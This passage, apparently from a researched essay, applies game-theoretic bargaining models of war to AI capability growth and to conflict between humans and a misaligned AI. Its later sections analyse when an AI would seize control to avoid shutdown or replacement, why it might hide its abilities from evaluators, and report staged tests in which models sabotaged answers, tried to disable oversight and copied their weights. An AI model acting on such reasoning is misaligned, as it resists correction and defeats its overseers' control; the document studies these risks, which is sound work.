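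Both caps have to limit something that governments can measure. Computing power is the easiest to measure because chips are physical objects, but it is only one source of capability. In Chadefaux's formula with equal weights, if algorithms become four times as good, computing power has to fall to a quarter to keep power constant. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore let AI systems grow stronger as algorithms improved. Developers might also save up better algorithms during the cap and use them all at once when it ended, which would turn steady growth into a late jump. Both kinds of cap are still proposals in late 2026.

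Goldstein was pessimistic about bargaining with AI systems over the right to improve themselves, since even a limited right would shift some power. But a shift can be compatible with peace if it is small relative to the cost of war. Keeping the shift small is harder, because each improvement may help an AI system make the next one. An off-switch leaves less room for compromise because, like the mountain pass in Fearon's model, it is all or nothing: people either can turn a system off or cannot.

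**Staged increases.** Developers could raise capability by a set amount, then stop while others test the result and decide whether the next increase goes ahead. The pause does little unless the declining side can refuse the next stage. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the total and *p* will rise by 0.30 in three stages of 0.10. If the later stages will go ahead whatever the tests show, a patient declining side faces a total shift of 0.30, far above its threshold of 0.11. If it can refuse the second stage, it has to accept a shift of only 0.10, which is below the threshold. Staging then turns growth over time into a series of concessions whose pace the declining side can control.

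The ability to refuse could disappear in practice even if it still existed formally. A company that has spent heavily on the next stage, or fears that a competitor will get there first, has strong reasons to find the test results acceptable. Several leading developers publish policies that link more capable models to stronger safeguards, but they largely decide for themselves when a model has met the conditions. Stages also have to be predictable, because if a planned step of 0.10 turns out to be 0.30, the tests will reveal it only after the shift has happened.

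**Verification.** The model of hidden arming gives a reason to check what developers are doing. In the example, a 53 percent chance of detection was enough to prevent arming when the response was war. A 63 percent chance is enough with a milder response, in which inspectors who discover the new capability can have it dismantled and the rising side loses only what it spent. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a fine that left the capability in place would have to exceed 0.34 to prevent arming, which is more than the 0.32 the rising side could expect from peace without arming.

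Large training runs are relatively easy to detect because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ calculations. The rule applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

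A finished model is harder to monitor because its developer can copy it, improve it with further training or connect it to better tools, all without another large training run. Inspectors would therefore need to test unreleased models directly and repeat the tests as the models changed. Developers have reason to resist this, because an inspector who examines a model closely may learn how to reproduce it. This is a version of the third-party problem, in which reassuring one rival means falling behind another.

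The timing of detection matters as much as inspectors' access. In the model of hidden arming, detection prevents war because it comes before the new strength takes effect. If a company's unreleased model is already helping to design the next one or run the company's defences, others may discover it too late to restore the earlier balance. Verification could also add to the cost of guarding if inspectors have to watch every developer indefinitely. It would save money only if the parties trusted the results enough to spend less on other protection.

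## Converting AI capability growth into a shift in power

The tests for war require the change in *p*, the rising side's chance of winning. Inspectors can count a developer's chips and test its models, and AI researchers report benchmark scores, training loss and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but none of these results measures *p* directly. Converting them to *p* takes several steps, and steady growth in capability can become a jump in power in the process.

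### From capability to the odds of winning

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Training loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gave the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words in a text. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51.

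METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), this length doubled about every seven months for years, and more recently every three to four months.

All of these figures measure performance on tests, and some of the capability may be lost in deployment. A study in METR's *Notes* (2026) found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests. Deployment also depends on how many copies of a model the available chips can run and on whether institutions are willing to use it. Deployment can take years, but the owner of a new model can also install it overnight on every machine that ran the old one.

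Deployed AI then has to produce resources that matter in a conflict, such as money, weapons or access to an enemy's networks. A model that finds software flaws could provide that access within days, but one that designs better missiles adds little until a factory has built them.

The last step is to convert resources into odds of winning. A large advantage in resources may change little if the opponent can still do unacceptable damage. But even a small advantage may be decisive if it lets one side disable the other's forces before they can respond.

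Any of these steps can smooth out a jump or create one. If companies take three years to adopt a model that was far better than earlier ones, its effect on *p* may be gradual. If a government connects many AI systems to its defences on a single day, *p* may jump even though the systems have improved steadily for years.

### How steady growth can produce a jump

The Arena leaderboard, on which people vote for the better of two AI answers, converts a gap in capability into a chance of winning a vote. Stanford HAI (2026) reported ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba in March 2026. On the standard scale for such ratings, this 54-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time, and a 400-point gap would raise that to 91 percent.

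The same kind of S-shaped curve can represent the odds of winning a war:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*sg*)).

Here *g* is the rising side's lead in capability, which is negative while that side is behind and zero at parity, and *s* measures how strongly a lead affects the outcome. Suppose *g* grows by 1 every year. The values of *s* in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured *s* for AI.

| Change in *g* over the year | Rise in *p* if *s* = 1 | Rise in *p* if *s* = 4 |
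|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Capability grows by the same amount in every row, but power shifts most in the year the rising side overtakes the other. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the threshold for a jump in power between very patient sides is 0.25. That year's shift is well above the threshold if *s* = 4 and just below it if *s* = 1. The shift reaches the threshold at about *s* = 1.02, so a small error in estimating *s* can change whether the shift exceeds it.

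Growth that falls just short of the one-period threshold can still lead to war. With *s* = 1, *p* rises from 0.38 to 0.82 in the two years after *g* reaches −0.5. If the sides are patient and can see that far ahead, this total shift of 0.44 makes war certain by Krainin's test. Dividing the crossing year into months would make each step smaller but leave the total unchanged.

When *s* is high, the declining side gets little warning from the current odds. In the *s* = 4 column, *p* is still only 0.12 at the start of the crossing year, so the declining side would have to decide on a preventive war based on a forecast, while it still had an 88 percent chance of winning.

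A large jump in capability can also leave power almost unchanged. If *s* = 4 and *g* jumps from −4 to −2, *p* rises by less than 0.001 because the rising side is still far behind.

The shift in the crossing year depends only on the product of *s* and the yearly growth in the lead. If *g* grows by 2 a year instead of 1, the shift with *s* = 1 is 0.46 instead of 0.24. Faster AI progress could therefore push a shift over the threshold without any break in the trend.

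### The dispute over continuous and discontinuous takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed an AI system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of this work itself, each improvement increases the quality-weighted effort, so improvement accelerates unless further progress becomes harder at a similar rate. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive.

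Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on catastrophic risks from AI, compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, one improvement eventually leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), counting itself. The total is 10 when *k* = 0.9 and 100 when *k* = 0.99, so a small change in *k* can greatly change the outcome. If *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky also cited human evolution, since human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, but only humans have travelled to the Moon.

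Paul Christiano replied in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at something valuable, someone will probably have built one that is slightly worse. Many companies are looking for profitable improvements, so they are unlikely to miss a large one for long. Christiano thought chimpanzees were a poor comparison because evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. Evolution could have missed easy gains in that ability for millions of years, whereas AI developers look for such gains directly.

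In models based on computing power, AI capability grows fast but continuously. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson modelled progress as the product of more computing and more efficient algorithms, with AI automating a growing share of the research. His central estimate was about three years from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Even without a sudden jump, governments that renegotiate once a year would have only about three chances to revise a deal in that time.

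The two camps disagree mainly about whether the decisive advances will be a few deep insights or many small improvements. If one insight accounts for most of the gain, whoever finds it may quickly get far ahead. If progress comes from thousands of small refinements, competitors can usually find similar ones, so a leader's advantage grows more slowly.

Events have led both camps to revise their views. In 2023 Yudkowsky said GPT-4 was smarter than the method behind it had seemed likely to produce. This suggests that general abilities can arrive gradually as developers scale up their systems. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the change from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world would more likely take years than decades, and might take months.

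Christiano and Yudkowsky also recorded forecasts of whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, who gave it at least twice the probability, though both considered it unlikely. It is also stronger evidence about speed than about continuity, because a steep but steady trend could have produced it.

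Davidson has also moved towards expecting faster growth. In 2025 Davidson and a co-author estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that, once AI had automated AI research, software improvements alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. One objection is that many new algorithms help only when developers also use more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. If past progress relied on such techniques, it would overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson concluded that the effect is probably small, because companies are likely to remeasure their progress every few months, but asked them to publish the data that would settle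 the question.

For the bargaining tests, Christiano could be right about capability while Yudkowsky is right about power. In the *s* = 4 column of the table, for example, capability stays on its trend, but *p* still rises by 0.76 in a year.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, at which smaller language models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them.

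Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 60 percent to 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent, its score goes from under 1 percent to 3, 11, 35 and 100 percent. When researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, much of the apparent jump disappeared.

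Scoring may not explain every sudden jump in model performance. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models performed near chance on some tasks until their training loss fell below a particular level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

In a conflict, however, the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one. An operation with 100 steps that must all work succeeds 37 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and 90 percent of the time if each is 99.9 percent reliable. By Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, this is a smooth improvement in reliability, but the danger to a rival would still increase suddenly.

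People who use AI at work have described thresholds of this kind. The programmer Willison (2026) thought that models released in November 2025 were only incrementally better, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder coding problems. An OpenAI researcher similarly said in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that progress had felt sudden because the tools had become reliable enough to be useful.

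The declining side acts on what it expects, so it also matters whether anyone can foresee a capability threshold. If nobody foresees a jump, nobody fights to prevent it, although the jump may lead to new demands afterwards. But even a vague fear of jumps can cause a war. A one-off 20 percent chance that *p* will rise by 0.76 has the same expected size as a certain rise of about 0.15, which is enough to cause war between patient sides if war would destroy a tenth of the total. Measures that give partial credit could make such fears more accurate by showing how close a system is to the capability threshold.

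### Measurements from 2026

**Training loss.** *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed that AI developers use training loss to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own figures from testing 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's code that they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found a sharp break in the trend. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year at the earlier rate and rises by about 17 percent a year at the later one.

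The break may not mark a lasting change of pace. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, barely differ, which fits that explanation. It also mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

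If gw is right, the fast decline will slow once OpenAI has caught up. That would be more reassuring about the long run than about the next year or two, because a delayed gain that arrives all at once resembles the late jump. A rival has to respond to the change when it comes, even if the average change over several years is unremarkable.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that it does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, put their capability scores at 127 and 149. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, forecasters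 cannot convert a forecast of loss into a forecast of *p*.

**Capability scores.** Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures and found that on three, reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

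Epoch AI's scores roughly measure that jump. The early reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the best earlier model had scored 130. At 6 points a year, the difference equals about 13 months of progress. This was a discontinuity, but a limited one, and other companies had reasoning models within months.

The index showed no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered a hypothesis in December to explain this, which was that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, so a better predictor of text might not gain as much from extended reasoning.

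**Progress inside Anthropic.** Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

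The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposed another cause, the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI's pace had already doubled when it introduced them in 2024, and Anthropic's may have doubled later for the same reason. Both explanations imply that power could shift faster now than before 2025. But a new training method raises the pace only once, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising it.

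**Progress inside Google.** In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, in connection with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

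Both statements could be true if AI's help replaced other sources of progress that had weakened, or if most of the help came after the period the October report covered. The steady index is evidence against a recent leap in capability at Google, but it doesn't rule out a jump in power, because steady growth may still put one side ahead of its rival.

**ARC-AGI-3** is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's posts on the two models.

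Steady growth in ability can produce such a rise. If all the puzzles are equally difficult and an S-shaped curve converts ability into a score, a model that improves steadily from 1 percent to 75 percent over eight months would score only about 15 percent after four. The remaining 60 points would come in the second half, although ability grew no faster then. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which would make the rise more gradual.

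The result implies that AI systems can go from almost no success to widespread success at a new kind of problem between one annual summit and the next. It cannot show whether the same would happen in a conflict, where the opponent adapts and mistakes may be impossible to undo. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a gain of almost 30 points from a change in how people used the same model. A measure of the model alone would not capture that gain.

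The choice of measure can decide whether a shift exceeds the threshold. In the table below, the rising side's lead grows by 1 a year at first, then its growth speeds up as much as each measure did, while the rival keeps its old pace. This is only an illustration, because none of these measures is in the units of *g*.

| Measure | Speed-up | Shift in the crossing year if *s* = 0.25 | Shift if *s* = 1 |
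|---|---|---|---|
| Google's internal index | None | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | 2 times | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI's training loss | 7.1 times | 0.42 | 0.94 |

If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the threshold is 0.25. Only the last row exceeds it when *s* = 0.25, and the last two rows exceed it when *s* = 1. Better measurement of AI progress would help to choose between the rows, but *s* depends on weapons, defences and institutions, which AI laboratories do not measure.

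### Common errors

Several mistakes can make a shift in power look larger or smaller than it is.

- A jump on a benchmark is not a jump in power. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in six months the best models went from struggling at the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. The same models could not yet do the work of Epoch AI's own staff.

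- People and institutions also gain from AI, and *g* measures only the difference between the two sides. If the rising side gains 1 a year and the declining side gains 0.8, the lead grows by 0.2. With *s* = 4, the shift in the crossing year is then 0.20 instead of 0.76.

- Equal progress does not always keep a gap constant. Mantell and Stewart put the best openly available models six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity. If a follower stays six and a half months behind on Epoch AI's general index, the gap is about 8 points when everyone advances by 14 points a year and about 15 points when everyone advances by 28.

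- Public models may understate what their developers have. Mowshowitz noted that public models alone were consistent with a single step up and no change in the rate of progress, whereas including internal models made an acceleration visible. The declining side may therefore be estimating *p* from old information.

- A doubling time for task length is not a growth rate for power. Tasks that double in length every four months become eight times as long in a year, but *p* cannot exceed 1. The effect also depends on whether the longer tasks include ones that matter in a conflict.

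- Several rising measures may share the same bias. The three that accelerated in Epoch AI's analysis concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If winning a conflict depends on judgment of that kind, *p* may be rising more slowly than the scores suggest.

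## Applying the tests to humans and a misaligned AI

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War* applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Goldstein expects conflicting goals because AI systems learn their goals from rewards during training, and may learn goals their developers did not intend. Resources and freedom of action are also useful for almost any goal, so AI systems could compete with people for them.

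In this kind of argument, "wants" and "expects" summarise how an AI system reliably behaves, as Mohseni made explicit. The argument therefore does not depend on whether AI systems have inner experiences.

Goldstein set aside much weaker systems, which people could easily control, and much stronger ones, which would have little or no reason to bargain with people. AI systems between these extremes could fight a war without having a government. Identical copies of one system could act together, or different systems could wage a guerrilla campaign inside an existing country.

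### Goldstein's causes of war

Goldstein thought a war between humans and AI systems fairly likely, partly because the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought a war of this kind, and people who think of AI as just a tool may be overconfident. If people put their own chance of winning at 95 percent and the AI systems put theirs at 30 percent, no division of the resources at stake would seem to both sides at least as good as war, unless war would destroy at least a fifth of those resources.

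A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. AI systems may have no civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggested giving them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. But in the bargaining model, limiting the damage a war would do lowers *d*, so a smaller power shift is enough to start one.

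The tests address power shifts as a cause of war. Goldstein gave three reasons to expect such shifts: models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, some abilities have emerged suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. Goldstein was pessimistic about bargains over self-improvement or an off-switch because they would also shift power.

### Whether steady growth is safer

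Goldstein inferred from Fearon's 1996 result that sudden increases in power "may be among the most dangerous", because rational parties can avoid war by bargaining when the increases are continuous. Historical examples of sudden shifts include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. But Fearon's result covers only power gained through concessions, and Krainin's test is the relevant one for capability that grows with time.

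Suppose an AI's chance of winning a war against people rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 over five years. War would destroy a fifth of the total, and both sides have a yearly discount factor δ of 0.95. People can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the whole stream from fighting now. In five years the AI will be able to secure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is worth 0.43 today. These add up to 1.07, more than the whole stream, so war is certain, even if the growth comes in sixty monthly steps of less than one percentage point each.

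The test rules out peace if the rise takes less than about nine years, or less than about 44 years if δ is 0.99. Davidson's central estimate was that most of takeoff would take three years, and steady growth at that speed would be little safer than a jump.

Goldstein also quoted the political scientist Jack Levy, who gave a different reason to fear fast shifts. Rapid shifts leave the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation, and its leaders may take the speed as a sign of how far the shift will go. Because this argument is about speed, it applies to a steep, steady climb as much as to a jump. One of Goldstein's own examples was gradual. Athens built up its power over about half a century before the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of that growth.

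### When shutdown is cheap

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers may be able to switch it off and return to an earlier model with very little loss. In the bargaining model, switching it off counts as a war with a very low *d*. If *d* is 0.02, a power shift of about 2 percentage points makes war certain between patient sides.

For example, the AI might have a 1 percent chance of defeating an attempted shutdown now and a 4 percent chance after its next upgrade. If the company acts now, it can expect 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.970 of everything at stake. After the upgrade, the AI could secure 0.04 × 0.98 = 0.039 by force, which would leave the company with at most 0.961. The company therefore shuts the AI down now, even though it would very probably win later too.

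Such a "war" may just be an engineer stopping a program, so a high chance of it is not alarming in itself. The greater worry is that the company may count only its own losses. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, pointed out that a company gets the benefit of replacing a misaligned system, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. The company might therefore start a fight in which it expects to lose 0.02 but society could lose far more.

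Mohseni modelled a milder choice, in which people can halt AI progress and keep their current deal. For example, this deal might give people 60 and the AI 40. With further progress the two could produce 200 together, but the AI would then be strong enough to leave people with only 50. People would therefore halt progress, even though both sides would do better with a split of 80 for people and 120 for the AI. If the AI could commit to a later split, people would halt only when no split improved on the current deal for both sides. Better alignment does not always help, because it can also improve the current deal, which gives people more to lose if progress continues. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halted a moderately aligned AI in more cases than one with no alignment.

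The threat of a halt gives a capable AI a reason to hide its abilities. In Mohseni's model, the AI hides them if its loss from hiding is less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance that evaluators miss the deception. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch 30 percent of deceptions, it hides whenever the loss is below 7. An aligned AI that valued continuing would hide its abilities too, so concealment would not prove bad intentions. The result assumes that highly capable systems are fairly rare, since people might otherwise halt even systems that appeared weak. Mohseni advised against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

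### When war would destroy half of everything

Fighting an AI does more damage once hospitals, power grids and banks depend on it. If war would destroy half of everything in dispute, no shift in power can meet the inefficiency condition. Even if an AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.2 to 1, it could leave people half, which is more than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 they can expect from fighting now. They might still fight if they expected the AI to keep that half as well.

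This protection lasts only while war remains destructive. If the AI will later be able to win while destroying less than 40 percent of everything, patient people would fight immediately, even though that war would destroy half of everything.

Salib and Goldstein thought the damage from a war would stay high for a long time. People facing defeat could wreck their own factories and power stations, as retreating armies have burned crops. To avoid this damage, an AI would need weapons that killed people without harming anything useful and worked too fast for anyone to respond. Mohseni was less confident, because the damage people can do would have to grow as fast as the AI's output to remain a large loss. If people can destroy 50 units of output, an AI that produces 100 would lose half, but one that produces 1,000 would lose only a twentieth.

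Deep dependence on AI may therefore prevent a war for a while, but it does not stop people from losing power peacefully, as in gradual disempowerment.

### When an AI expects its developer to replace it

An individual AI may be about to lose all its power even as AI systems as a group grow stronger. *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes this problem for an AI considering a takeover. Further training might change its goals, or its developers might abandon it because a newer model had overtaken it. An AI that expects a successor with different goals is the declining side, and people are the rising side.

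Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of winning if it acts now and no chance after its replacement, so people's *p* will rise from 0.9 to 1. With *d* = 0.02, the AI can expect 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 from fighting. Once people have replaced it, they can secure 0.98 by force, so they can credibly promise to devote at most 0.02 to its goals. Since 0.098 is more than 0.02, a patient AI fights. It would do so with any chance of winning above about 2 percent, or above 25 percent if war would destroy a fifth of the total.

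A rising side normally does better to wait, but for an AI the risk of being replaced can outweigh the benefit. If an AI's chance of winning doubles every year, it does better to wait only if its developer is less than 50 percent likely to replace it within the year. Leading developers now release new models several times a year, so an AI could have reason to act while it is still weak. That would be dangerous for people, but they would have a better chance of winning than if the AI had waited.

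An AI whose successors will share its goals can wait and leave any fight to them. Developers could vary the goals of each generation to prevent this, but each model would then have more reason to act before it is replaced.

Some evidence fits this case. In tests that Salib and Goldstein describe, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The situations were staged, and the models are now old. The tests show that a model can resist replacement, but not that it would start a fight it expected to lose.

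People could offer to preserve a retired model or devote some resources to its goals, but it could not hold them to the promise. An impatient AI is easier to satisfy. With δ = 0.5, the AI in the example values a fight at 0.098/(1 − 0.5) = 0.196, so people could avert a fight by giving it a fifth of the current period's benefits.

### A model of the confrontation question

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models when an AI would do better to seize control than to keep cooperating. The AI receives a benefit of 1 for each period it keeps running. If it cooperates, people may shut it down permanently in any period, with probability *h*. If it seizes control, it takes a loss of *C*, gives up the current period's benefit, and never faces shutdown again.

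Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − *h*)) to the AI, and seizing control is worth δ/(1 − δ) − *C*. The AI gains by fighting if *C* is less than

δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − *h*)).

| δ | Chance of shutdown per period (*h*) | Value of cooperating | Value of control before costs | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | None |

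A patient AI would give up almost 49 periods' benefits to remove a 1 percent risk of shutdown, while an impatient one would not fight even to remove a 50 percent risk. If fighting involved no losses, the AI would prefer to fight when its discount factor δ is above 1/(1 + √*h*), where *h* is the risk of shutdown. This threshold is about 0.91 for a 1 percent risk. An aligned AI would give so much weight to avoiding harm to people that it would never fight.

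Saklakov then let people respond by choosing whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose by fighting people who trust it, the game has two equilibria, or pairs of choices that neither side wants to change alone. In the peaceful equilibrium, people trust the AI and it cooperates. In the violent one, each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. If the AI would gain by fighting, only the violent equilibrium remains. Saklakov drew the same conclusion for an AI that is exactly indifferent, reasoning that people would not risk trusting it. Even a harmless AI could end up in the violent equilibrium if people could not tell that it was harmless.

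The results depend heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. In the first row of the table, an AI that had a 50 percent chance of success and got nothing if it failed could expect only 49.5 from fighting. It would do better to cooperate even if fighting cost nothing.

The model also leaves out bargaining. With δ = 0.99 and *C* = 40, the AI fights if the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period. If people cut that chance to 0.5 percent, it would cooperate, because removing the risk would then be worth at most about 32 to it, which is less than *C*. People could prevent a war by promising to make this cut, but the AI would have to trust them to keep the promise. Some of the conflicts that are inevitable in the model are therefore commitment problems.

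Finally, the AI in the model never grows stronger, so it fights immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledged that an AI might wait if its chances were going to improve. Such an AI may sincerely prefer to cooperate today but prefer to fight in a year, so people have to judge its future incentives as well as its present ones. Saklakov warned that even checking its present incentives could require an impractical amount of computation in the worst case.

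### The case for law and trade

Some writers think that people could live peacefully with misaligned AI systems that develop within law and trade. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposed giving misaligned AI systems legal freedoms. An AI that expects to be shut down if it reveals its goals has a reason to pretend to be aligned. With legal protection, it could negotiate openly, which might also prevent some of the misunderstandings that lead to war.

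Salib and Goldstein formalized this idea. They started from current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. People and the AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

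The two sides cannot solve this with a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubted that a legal ban on shutting AI systems down would work, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems improved. They proposed letting AI systems own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. A court can enforce a small exchange, such as computing power for a new cancer drug, and many such exchanges could together become very valuable. With the payoffs above, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner once future trade was worth more than 2,000 to each. The two sides would still need to trust each other, because each would still do best to attack if it expected the other to attack.

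In the tests, trade works by increasing the loss from war. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the total, which puts the threshold for patient sides at 0.11. If trade makes the total a quarter larger and war would end that trade, the loss from war is 0.35 out of 1.25, or 28 percent, and the threshold rises to 0.39. Gradual growth could help because it gives people and AI systems time to build up trade before a large shift in power.

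Trade may become less valuable to the AI as it grows stronger. Salib and Goldstein replied that a highly capable AI would have much more valuable work to do than minor tasks, so it might pay people to do them even if it could do them better. Mohseni objected that this shows only that human work would be worth something, but it might be worth less than the land, food and energy that people need. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor was invented, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Salib and Goldstein accepted that trade could break down if AI systems were short of something people also need, such as energy.

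Trade offers less protection against war today if both sides can see that it will end. An AI might trade until people have nothing left to offer and then attack, and people who expect this have a reason to fight while they are still strong.

Property rights could also speed up the power shift, because an AI with an income can buy computing power and weapons. Salib and Goldstein accepted this risk, arguing that without rights, an AI strong enough to threaten people but not to overpower them would fight immediately, so rights would at worst delay the war. They also proposed withdrawing the rights from any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. But people might no longer be able to win a delayed war, and the claim that war is certain without rights depends on the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose. They acknowledged that other reasonable payoffs would give a different game. If peace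 was already possible without rights, granting them to a fast-growing AI could create the power shift that leads to war.

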